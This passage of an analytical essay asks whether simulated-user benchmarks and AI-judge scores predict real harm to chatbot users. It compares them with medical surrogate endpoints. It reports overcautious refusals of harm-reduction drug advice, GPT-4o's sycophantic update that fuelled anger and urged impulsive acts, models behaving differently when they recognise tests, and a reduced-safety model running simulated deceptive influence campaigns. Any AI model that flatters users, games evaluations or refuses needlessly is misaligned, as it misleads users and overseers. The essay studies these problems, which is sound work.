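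These correlations compare averages for 27 groups of conversations, not individual conversations. The groups are made up of nine models at three levels of difficulty or with three types of document. Averaging removes much of the disagreement between people. Two people who worked on the same problem with the same tutor gave different ratings 85% of the time. Grouping by difficulty also raises the correlation if the simulation gives lower ratings on harder problems, as people do, but this does not help anyone choose a model.

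The study also lets readers separate the judge's errors from the simulated user's. When GPT-4o rated the real conversations, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for documents. When a simulated user also replaced the person in the conversation, the correlations fell to 0.77 and 0.70. In document writing, the simulated user reduced agreement with people's ratings more than the judge did.

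The profiles made the test easier than the one developers face. GPT-4o extracted each profile from the real user's own conversation, including which mathematical concepts the person seemed to understand. A developer with a new model has no such conversation. Dou and colleagues reused stored profiles to rank 18 models, including GPT-5, but did not ask people to rate the newer models.

### Easier customers than real ones

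Two studies of customer service had less favourable results for simulated users. Both used τ-bench, a benchmark in which a chatbot has to change orders or bookings in a database while following a company's rules. A language model normally plays the customer, but in these studies people did.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people for 165 airline and shopping tasks with a chatbot, and compared them with 31 simulated customers. The chatbot completed 63.6% of tasks with people. It completed more with most of the general-purpose models that played customers, up to 77.8%.

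Simulated customers tended to supply the details at once and seldom lost patience. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. The researchers combined measures of behaviour, task success and feedback into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulated customer scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

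Simulated feedback was also too generous. GPT-5.1 rated the chatbot's human-likeness higher than people did by 55% of the length of the scale, and its overall quality by 18%. But GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than people about whether the chatbot had completed the task, contrary to the claim in the paper's abstract that simulated feedback is uniformly more positive.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to do 18 shopping tasks with a chatbot. The chatbot had already attempted each task five times with a simulated customer, and the researchers chose three tasks at each success rate from 0% to 100%. The simulated success rate therefore averaged 50%, which looks close to the 45.2% rate with Americans.

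The overall rates are similar even though the simulation erred in opposite directions on different tasks. The chatbot succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans on tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulated customer, and with 39.0% on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. Regression to the mean may explain part of these differences, because the researchers sorted the tasks by simulated success rates based on only five attempts each.

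The simulated customer was a poorer substitute for Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English than for white Americans who spoke standard English. Across the difficulty levels, the chatbot's success rates with the simulated customer differed from its rates with real people by an average of 20.3 points for the first group and 11.7 points for the second. The chatbot succeeded with 39.4% of the first group and 50.6% of the second. A company that tested only with simulated customers would miss that difference in service.

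A chatbot's score also depends on which model plays the customer. On the full set of 115 shopping tasks, the same chatbot succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who updated the simulated customer between two tests could mistake a higher score for an improvement in the chatbot.

Failures also had different causes with simulated and human users. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations from each group. The chatbot alone was at fault in 49% of the conversations with simulated users and 24% of those with humans. The user alone was at fault in 40% of the simulated conversations and 62% of the human ones. Human users misread instructions or did only part of the task. A chatbot that could recover from these mistakes would serve people better, but testing with simulated users gives developers less reason to build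 one.

### Why the verdicts differ

Dou and colleagues measured whether simulated ratings correlate with human ones, whereas the customer-service studies measured whether simulated users behave like people and produce the same success rates. If three chatbots succeed with 50%, 60% and 70% of real customers, and with 65%, 75% and 85% of simulated ones, the correlation is perfect even though every simulated rate is 15 points too high.

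Seshadri and colleagues used only one chatbot, as did Zhou and colleagues in their main comparison, so their results cannot show whether simulated customers would lead a buyer to choose the wrong chatbot. A correlation of 0.77 also doesn't measure whether simulated ratings are too generous.

The studies also measured different outcomes. SimulatorArena reports correlations with users' ratings, while *Lost in Simulation* relies on τ-bench's automatic check of the database. Zhou and colleagues found that, among conversations that failed this check, people considered 70.6% successful. A simulation could therefore match users' ratings but not the results of the database check, or the reverse.

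In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), simulated users could identify the most popular model but were little help in finding the one that suited a particular person. The study had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four versions of Meta's Llama models and rank them. GPT-4o then played each person, using a profile that included their background and values. The overall popularity of the four models correlated at 0.98 between real and simulated users. But GPT-4o chose the same favourite as the person it was playing in only 32% of trials, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

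Even the 0.98 is less impressive than it looks, because it comes from only four models and ranking them by reply length would have worked almost as well. The two most popular versions wrote the longest opening replies (355 characters on average), followed by the standard version (306) and the least popular one (262). People and GPT-4o both tended to prefer longer replies, and both rewarded sycophancy, so simulated preferences are no better a guide to users' interests than real ones.

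### Reactions to the scored behaviour

Simulated users in a behavioural benchmark need to react as people do to the behaviour it scores. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) tested this using real conversations in which a chatbot had clearly challenged or endorsed a user's belief. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. GPT-6 Luna, playing the same users from the same point in the conversation, pushed back after 27.1% of each.

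When simulating users, Luna reacted mainly to whether the chatbot was right. After a challenge, it pushed back 21% of the time when the chatbot's position was correct and 49% when it was wrong. Real users did so 19% and 24% of the time, respectively. In one conversation, a user had argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot agreed with part of the argument. The real user then repeated the claim, but Luna, playing that user, explained why it was false.

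A test of sycophancy needs users who insist when they are wrong. A simulated user who objects mainly to errors tests whether a model accepts valid corrections instead, which is a serious flaw. Other simulated users, including GPT-6.1 Sol and two Claude models, came closer to the real difference between challenges and endorsements but pushed back far too often overall. AI judges supplied all the labels, so the exact rates are uncertain.

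Simulated participants did even worse in a test of reliance. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) had language models play part of the *Rel-A.I.* game, in which people decide whether to rely on an answer after seeing only its opening words. The best model missed the human reliance rates by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Its estimates of how much reliance differed between subjects, such as mathematics and law, were off by 8.3 points, whereas assuming no difference would have given an error of 4.6 points. Wang and Hu tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, so the leading models might do better.

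Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, came closest to checking whether a better score with simulated users means a better result for people. They trained a small model in conversations with a language model instructed to play a user. AI judges scored the small model's performance with that simulated user at 68.5 out of 100 before training and 88.5 after. But when people compared its writing help with the untrained version's, they showed no measurable preference, choosing the trained model 50.6% of the time (95% interval 46.5% to 54.9%).

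The researchers trained another copy with a simulated user that had itself learned from real users' messages. People preferred that copy to the untrained version 58.1% of the time. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) also reports that trained simulated users match SimulatorArena's human ratings better than those given only instructions. But training does not reliably solve the problem. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, four models specially trained for such roles scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the index, well below the best general-purpose models, probably because they struggled with complicated instructions.

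### What simulation can replace

Simulated users need the least realism when the goal is to find failures. In one ImpactBench conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and an outline. The model supplied both and then wrote a whole essay, which it described as "ready to paste in". The transcript shows that the model can behave this way, and a teacher can judge whether the behaviour is acceptable regardless of who typed the request.

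Simulation also suits regression testing, which means repeating the same tests after each change to see whether anything has got worse. If the developer keeps the simulated user and judge fixed, many of their errors affect both versions of the chatbot and largely cancel out. This works less well if the developer also trains the chatbot on the simulated conversations, because the chatbot may learn to please that one simulated user, as Suh and colleagues' first model apparently did.

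Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers choosing between models compare many of them in simulation, then have people do a smaller set of tasks that covers every subject and includes easy and hard ones. Developers should report whether the ranking stays the same with people. If they use human conversations to improve the simulated user, they should test it on different conversations.

The bank could use simulation to discover that a chatbot sometimes invents an interest rate, and to confirm that an update fixed the problem. It would need real customers to learn how often they encounter such errors, whether some groups fare worse, and whether anyone moves their savings as a result. A six-turn simulation cannot show whether people become dependent on a chatbot over several months.

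When a trial would be unethical, researchers could compare simulated conversations with records of real ones, as Huang did. They could also follow up people who have already turned to a chatbot in a crisis.

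## What is lost when the check is skipped

A company that tests its chatbot only with simulated users and AI judges can publish good scores without knowing how the chatbot affects people. If the scores don't predict effects on users, the company may release a harmful model, hold back a harmless one or train the next model towards the wrong goal. Buyers who rely on the scores may choose the wrong product.

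### False reassurance and false alarm

A good score gives false reassurance if the model still harms its users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes its tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, reports that Fable 5.1 gave a harmless reply 99.3% of the time when a single message suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm. In longer conversations with a simulated user, it behaved appropriately throughout in only 60% of cases, with a margin of error of 14 points. Someone who saw only the first figure might think Anthropic had almost solved the problem. Neither figure measures what a distressed person would do after the conversation.

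A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic looked for signs of test awareness in the model's internal activity and linked such awareness to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts. According to cheema, the card gives little or no estimate of how much test awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

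A false alarm is a bad score for behaviour that does users little harm. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies to 94.7% of harmful requests, compared with 96.3% for Claude Opus 5, and most of the difference came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case, Fable 5.1 refused to give a dose but described how to make an injection safer. Many of the flagged replies discouraged drug use. Anthropic grades strictly to see more possible failures, which makes sense when the aim is to find problems. But the number of flagged replies doesn't measure whether the advice in them does more good than harm, and if the company trained the model until it gave no such replies, some people who use drugs might lose advice that protects them.

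Developers who rely on scores alone can also focus on the wrong problem. In Yu and colleagues' figures, Claude 3 Haiku refused 80.6% of test requests about violence or extremism and 84.8% of those for sexual content. Sexual content would still account for more failures in use, because it made up 5.93% of real queries, compared with 0.79% for violence. Multiplying each failure rate by its share of queries gives about 900 failures per 100,000 queries for sexual content and 150 for violence. (The paper's table gives violence the higher figure, which does not match its own formula.) A developer might still fix violence first because each failure could do more damage, but the refusal rates alone don't justify that choice.

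### The cost of a wrong ranking

How much a buyer gains from choosing a model by its score depends on *r*, the correlation between score and outcome across models. If score and outcome are normally distributed and linearly related, a model that scores one standard deviation better than average will, on average, have an outcome *r* standard deviations better. The best of ten scores drawn at random from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations better than the mean, so picking the top scorer of ten models improves the outcome by an average of 1.54 × *r* standard deviations over picking one at random.

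The table applies this to the bank, assuming as before that the share of customers who choose the worse savings account has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across models:

| Correlation across models | Average gain (standard deviations) | Fewer customers choosing the worse account, per 100 | Chance that the chosen model is worse than average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | −0.46 | −0.9 | 68% |
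| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.137 | 0.21 | 0.4 | 42% |
| 0.60 | 0.92 | 1.8 | 15% |
| 1 | 1.54 | 3.1 | 0.1% |

Shen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.137 between persuasiveness ratings and the size of belief shifts. They compared conversations, mostly with a single model, so the 0.137 row only illustrates how little a correlation of this size would help if it held across models. The real correlation across models could be higher, or it could be negative, in which case the bank would do better to choose at random.

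If a buyer has only a rough estimate of the correlation, their estimate of the gain will be rough too. In the earlier example, a ten-model study found a correlation of 0.60 with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.89, so the average gain could be anywhere from −0.08 to 1.37 standard deviations. The calculation also treats the models as independent. If the ten models were five pairs of near-identical ones, the multiplier would fall from 1.54 to 1.16.

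A small trial can help the bank choose a better model than a weak score would. The bank could pick three models at random, try each on 50 customers and keep the one with the best average outcome. With the spread in belief shifts assumed earlier (22 points between people and 3 between models), those averages would have a reliability of 0.48 and correlate with the models' true averages at √0.48, or 0.69. The best of three models is expected to be 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected gain is 0.69 × 0.85, or 0.59 standard deviations. That is almost three times the gain from using a score with a correlation of 0.137 to pick the best of ten, and the trial takes 150 people. The score would need a correlation of at least 0.38 to do as well. This applies only to outcomes that appear within one conversation. To detect an effect on loneliness, the bank would need many more people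 and several weeks.

A ranking that is correct for one group of users or one subject may not hold for others. Google DeepMind's experiments on manipulation found different effects in India than in Britain and the United States, and in finance than in health. Anthropic warns that most conversations in its automated audit are in English, so its scores underweight problems that are more common in other languages. If a score correlated with outcomes at 0.60 among English speakers but 0.10 among Hindi speakers, a bank in Delhi that relied on the English result would expect a gain of 0.92 standard deviations but get 0.15.

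### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have long faced a similar problem. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as blood pressure, that stands in for an outcome that matters to patients, such as a stroke. Surrogates make trials shorter and smaller, and therefore cheaper. The savings are a strong incentive to use them, since *Scoping and targeted reviews to support development of SPIRIT and CONSORT extensions* cites a median cost of up to $21.4 million for the large trials that usually precede a drug's approval.

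Some surrogates work well. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) gives the example of high blood pressure. Lowering it does not make anyone feel better straight away, but several large trials had shown that it reduces heart attacks and strokes. Developers of new drugs for the condition therefore needed to show only that they lowered blood pressure.

The best-known failure comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). After a heart attack, people with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and several drugs suppress such beats. The trial tested whether the drugs also prevented deaths. Its design favoured the drugs, because only patients whose irregular beats had become less frequent on one of them went on to the main comparison. By March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 patients had met this condition, and the researchers had randomly assigned them to stay on the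 drug or switch to a placebo.

Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on the matching placebos (3.0%). The *Preliminary report* (1989) puts the relative risk at 2.5, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 4.5. That is about one extra death for every 22 people treated. The researchers stopped giving both drugs. They continued testing a third drug, moricizine, in a second trial, but *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that they ended that trial early after an excess of cardiac deaths in the first two weeks of treatment.

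The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, which were a sign of danger, so researchers who measured only heartbeats would have counted all 1,727 patients as successes.

In a later case, American regulators approved the diabetes drug rosiglitazone in 1999, and European regulators in 2000, because it lowered blood sugar. About ten years later, larger analyses showed that it did not reduce cardiovascular risk and that people who took it were more likely to go to hospital with heart failure. It left the European market in 2010. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* reports that trials whose main outcome is a surrogate overestimate the benefits of treatments by more than 40%.

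### Patients and trials, conversations and models

*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two properties of a surrogate that are easy to confuse. One is at the individual level, where patients with better surrogate results have better outcomes, and the other is at the trial level, where treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. These correspond closely to conversation-level and cross-model correlations for chatbots.

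One example is breast cancer treated with drugs before surgery. In some patients, the pathologist finds no remaining cancer in the tissue removed, which doctors call a pathological complete response. In a pooled analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with a complete response had less than half the rate of relapse, death and similar events (a hazard ratio of 0.44). Across the trials, however, a treatment's effect on complete responses explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on those events (interval 0% to 25%). A complete response is therefore a good sign for a patient, but complete response rates are a poor basis for choosing between drugs. Likewise, a manipulation score might identify the conversations most likely to mislead people and still be useless for choosing between chatbots.

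The two levels sometimes agree. In one type of early breast cancer, treatments' effects on survival without relapse explained 85% of the variation in their effects on overall survival. Researchers learned this only by pooling eight trials that had measured both.

Benchmark scores are further removed from people than surrogate measures in medicine are. Doctors measure a heartbeat in the same patient whose survival they care about, whereas researchers can score a model on a benchmark without involving any users. But the comparison is too harsh on benchmarks in one way, because an irregular heartbeat matters only for its effects, while a chatbot's lie may be wrong even if it does no damage.

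### Training against the score

Developers use scores to change models as well as to compare them. CAST is most relevant when they change models, because a correlation found among existing models may disappear once a developer trains a model to improve its score.

A benchmark that counts compliments could predict harm without measuring its cause. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, one-sided facts made people's political views more extreme, while validation mainly made conversations more enjoyable. Suppose that only one-sidedness does harm, but that models that give more compliments also tend to be more one-sided, with a correlation of 0.80. The number of compliments then predicts harm with the same correlation. Training a model to cut compliments by two standard deviations will not reduce harm if it changes nothing else, although a developer relying on the correlation might expect harm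 to fall by 1.6 standard deviations. If the model replaces compliments with more one-sided evidence for the user's opinion, harm will rise while the benchmark score improves.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Yu and colleagues regard it as a general risk for safety benchmarks. Buyse and colleagues give three more specific reasons why improving a surrogate may not improve the outcome, and each could apply to chatbots.

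A treatment can affect the outcome in ways that bypass the surrogate. A drug that shrinks tumours may also be toxic, for example, and training a model to be less sycophantic may change its tone. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports markedly less sycophancy and slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. The two changes may be unrelated, but a user who finds a chatbot dismissive may ignore its good advice, and a sycophancy score would not measure that.

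A third factor may also affect both the surrogate and the outcome. Healthier patients tend to do well on both, which produces a correlation even if changing one has no effect on the other. General capability could produce a similar correlation for chatbots, since a more capable model may both score better and give better advice.

Doctors also respond to the surrogate. If a tumour does not shrink, they may prescribe stronger treatment, and the patient may end up doing as well as anyone else. Chatbot developers do something similar when they find a weakness and add instructions to the finished product. Before releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic changed the system prompt of its claude.ai app because the model sometimes described self-harm as an effective way of coping. This table shows the share of simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm in which each model behaved appropriately throughout:

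| | Without a system prompt | On claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58% | 100% |

Fable 5 scored lowest without the prompt and highest with it. The margins of error are as large as 14 points, so the order could be due to chance. But the size of the improvement shows that a model's score without the prompt may be a poor guide to the product people use. If a company built its own app on the model, the app would be closer to the score without the prompt unless the company added similar instructions.

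### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company released an update in April 2025 that had done well in tests and with users, then withdrew it within days.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which it rates a model's replies on several "reward signals" and adjusts the model to produce more highly rated ones. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

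Before the release, OpenAI had three relevant kinds of evidence:

- Automated tests, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy.
- A small number of users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares versions of a product on real users, and seemed to like it.
- Some of the expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly" off. Their concern was mainly about tone and style, and they did not explicitly report sycophancy.

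OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the experts' unease and went ahead with the release, which it later described as "the wrong call". The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model was behaving badly and changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

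OpenAI says that, besides flattering people, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. A benchmark that counted compliments might have missed much of this.

The A/B test was a weak check because ratings had also helped to train the model. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. An update trained partly to earn approval should do well on measures of approval, whatever else it does. OpenAI therefore tested the update on people, but measured an outcome that could not reveal the problem.

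Small tests can also miss rare harms. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. An update that seriously harmed one in 10,000 of them would harm 50,000 people, but a test with 10,000 users would include, on average, only one of those people.

OpenAI's account describes what the model did but gives no measurements of how it affected users, so the episode does not show that sycophancy scores predict harm. But a sycophancy test might have stopped the release, so the episode does support running behavioural benchmarks, even imperfect ones. OpenAI has since promised to add such tests to its release process. It also said it would block a release if indirect measures or testers' impressions suggest a problem with the model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good.

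That policy is easier to defend than using the same measures to certify a model as safe. A false alarm might delay a release by a week while people investigate, but if the company wrongly takes a doubtful score as proof of safety, the mistake may harm hundreds of millions of people.

### Scores in system cards

Many AI releases now come with company documents that report scores for sycophancy, wellbeing and manipulation. These documents influence buyers, journalists and regulators, but most of the scores come from automated tests.

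For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran an automated audit of about 4,100 sessions. One AI model acted out situations from a largely handwritten list, and another, Claude Mythos 5, scored the transcripts on several dozen qualities. Mythos 5 was also one of the models being compared. Mythos 5.1 did better overall than earlier models on sycophancy. Another quality was "good for the user", meaning behaviour that broadly supports users' flourishing, but this too was scored from transcripts, without following anyone's life. Anthropic treats the scores as useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on which situations it included.

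OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests for users under 18 on six subjects, including self-harm and emotional reliance. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all six. The scores measure how well replies follow OpenAI's rules for teenagers, so the improvement in emotional reliance does not show that teenagers became less dependent on the chatbot.

The way OpenAI chooses test conversations may also make new models look better than they are. It built its main set of difficult conversations around cases that its existing models were not handling well. Some of those failures were probably due to chance, so a new model would avoid some of them even if it were no better overall. OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in its tests of resistance to "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). It expected older models to do worse on these tests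 because the prompts had been designed to defeat them. It also warns that its scores do not estimate how often failures occur in ordinary use.

Anthropic recognises the need for human evidence most clearly when it assesses manipulation. Its policy defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model reaches the higher level, Tier 2, if it can run a deceptive influence campaign almost without human help, build and exploit people's trust, and change their beliefs over the long term without their noticing. To test for this, Anthropic had a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training run two campaigns on simulated social media for several simulated weeks. One aimed to discourage voting and the other to inflame social divisions.

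The model's median scores were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, up from 24.0 and 23.5 for Mythos 5. Both new scores were in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but the company classed the result as inconclusive. The scores were close to the maximum, so the test could no longer distinguish levels of ability near the threshold. Claude simulated the targets, and Anthropic accepts that only human participants can show whether people come to trust the model or whether a change in belief lasts.

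This is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but it leaves the company unable to tell whether the model has crossed the threshold the company set. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that, in the same kind of test, the model was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. More simulated campaigns can rank models in this way without showing whether the threshold has been crossed. The immediate danger is smaller than the scores suggest, because the fully trained versions of Mythos 5.1 refused to take part.

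Google DeepMind has shown that testing effects on people is feasible. The manipulation results it published with Gemini 3 Pro came from experiments with human participants, which it later extended to more than 10,000 people. The experiments measured short-term changes in belief and small real decisions, so they would not fully answer Anthropic's question about long-term trust either.

Evidence from outside the companies is also limited. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes that little is known about how chatbots affect the beliefs and mental health of their hundreds of millions of users, apart from a few public reports by OpenAI and Anthropic.

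### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act bans some forms of manipulation, but a high manipulation score alone does not show that a company has broken the law. As *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* explains, Article 5 prohibits systems that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The Act's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes.

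A regulator who found that a chatbot used guilt in 30% of its replies would still have to show that significant harm was likely. A company could not rely on a low rate as a complete defence either, because a chatbot can mislead people without using any of the cues that a benchmark counts. Without research showing that a score predicts harm, the two sides can only argue about what the score means, rather than use it as evidence of how likely harm is.

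Companies already use such tests in their compliance work. Anthropic's two levels of manipulation risk come from its document on how it meets the European code of practice and a Californian law on advanced AI. An inconclusive test therefore leaves a gap in the evidence Anthropic can give regulators and buyers.

Experiments cannot provide all the missing evidence, because researchers can ethically study only mild harms. A chatbot that persuades someone to risk a small bonus might not persuade them to risk their savings. Regulators could look for signs of serious harm in complaints, court cases and records of real conversations.

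### The case for going without

Cost is less of a reason to skip short experiments than it may seem. Dou and colleagues paid $5.33 for each conversation between a person and a chatbot. At that price, the study of 30 models and 15,000 people outlined earlier would cost about $80,000, plus researchers' time. Trials that last for weeks cost far more, as do trials with patients, teenagers or other groups who are hard to recruit.

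Time is a more serious problem. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, so a four-week trial of the first would still have been running when the second came out. If companies had to test every model on people for months, they would either release models much more slowly or publish results for models that few people still used. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* describes the same difficulty in medicine, where validating a surrogate can take years and cancel out the time the surrogate was supposed to save.

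Developers can forbid some behaviour without first running a trial, because it is wrong whatever its effect on users. For example, a chatbot that tells a suicidal person that a crisis line will never contact the emergency services may be making a false promise. Anthropic counts such promises as failures, and a developer can forbid them because people in danger are entitled to the truth.

Other rules rest on existing studies of people. Chatbots sometimes suggest that people who want to hurt themselves hold ice cubes instead. Anthropic discourages this advice because clinicians dispute it and research has not shown that it meaningfully reduces self-harm. Studies of people guided what to score in this case, but nobody has tested whether the final score predicts how users fare. A benchmark based on such studies is still more credible than one based only on its designers' intuition.

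None of this justifies using an untested score to predict effects on users, although medical researchers often do something similar. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* cites a review of 626 trials. Of these, 17% used a surrogate as their main outcome, and only a third of that group discussed whether the surrogate was valid.

### Validating once and rechecking

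A compromise is to validate the score instead of every model. Researchers would measure how a few dozen models affect people, and developers would then rely on the score for new models until the score is checked again. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* similarly suggests that developers could assess models by their manipulative behaviour before release if that behaviour turned out to be strongly associated with its effects.

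Under international guidelines for drug trials, as summarised in *Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging parameters as surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, a surrogate should have a plausible biological link to the outcome, evidence that it predicts the outcome in patients, and trials in which treatments' effects on the surrogate match their effects on the outcome. For a sycophancy score, that would mean a reason to think flattery affects judgement, a correlation across conversations between the score and the quality of users' decisions, and evidence that models which score better, or training that improves the score, lead to better decisions. Researchers studying sycophancy have made good progress on the first of these but have hardly begun on the third.

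Regulators can also let a product onto the market while validation continues. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts a complete response in early breast cancer as grounds for accelerated approval, but requires evidence of long-term benefit for full approval. Buyse and colleagues find this position ambiguous, because trials have not shown that complete response predicts treatments' effects. An AI company could likewise use benchmark scores to justify releasing a model, and commit to publishing a study of the model's users within six months.

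This would be easier for chatbots than for drugs in some ways. OpenAI could replace GPT-4o in about a day, and companies already give new versions to small groups of users before release. With those users' consent, companies could ask them a few weeks later what they decided and whether they regret it, instead of relying on ratings alone. But a chatbot can reach hundreds of millions of people before the first results arrive, so the company would need to decide in advance which findings would make it withdraw the model.

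A good surrogate can become less predictive over time, so it needs rechecking. In ten early trials in advanced bowel cancer, a treatment's effect on how long patients lived without their cancer getting worse explained 98% of the variation in its effect on survival. In a later analysis of 22 trials, it explained 46%. Better treatments had become available for patients whose cancer had progressed, so the first drug mattered less to how long they lived. For a benchmark, the same fall would reduce the average gain from picking the highest-scoring of ten models from 1.52 to 1.04 standard deviations. The score would still be useful, but buyers who hadn't rechecked it would overestimate how much they gained by using it.

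Developers should recheck whether a score predicts user outcomes when they start training models to improve it, and when chatbots gain a feature such as memory or reach a new group of users. They would learn little from a single new model. Even if scores and outcomes have a correlation of 0.60, the standard deviation of outcomes among models with the same score is 80% as large as among all models, so one surprising result could easily be chance. With twelve new models and an observed correlation of 0.60, the 95% interval for the true correlation would run from 0.04 to 0.87. Few companies release that many substantially different models in a year, so they would have to pool their results or let an outside body run the study.
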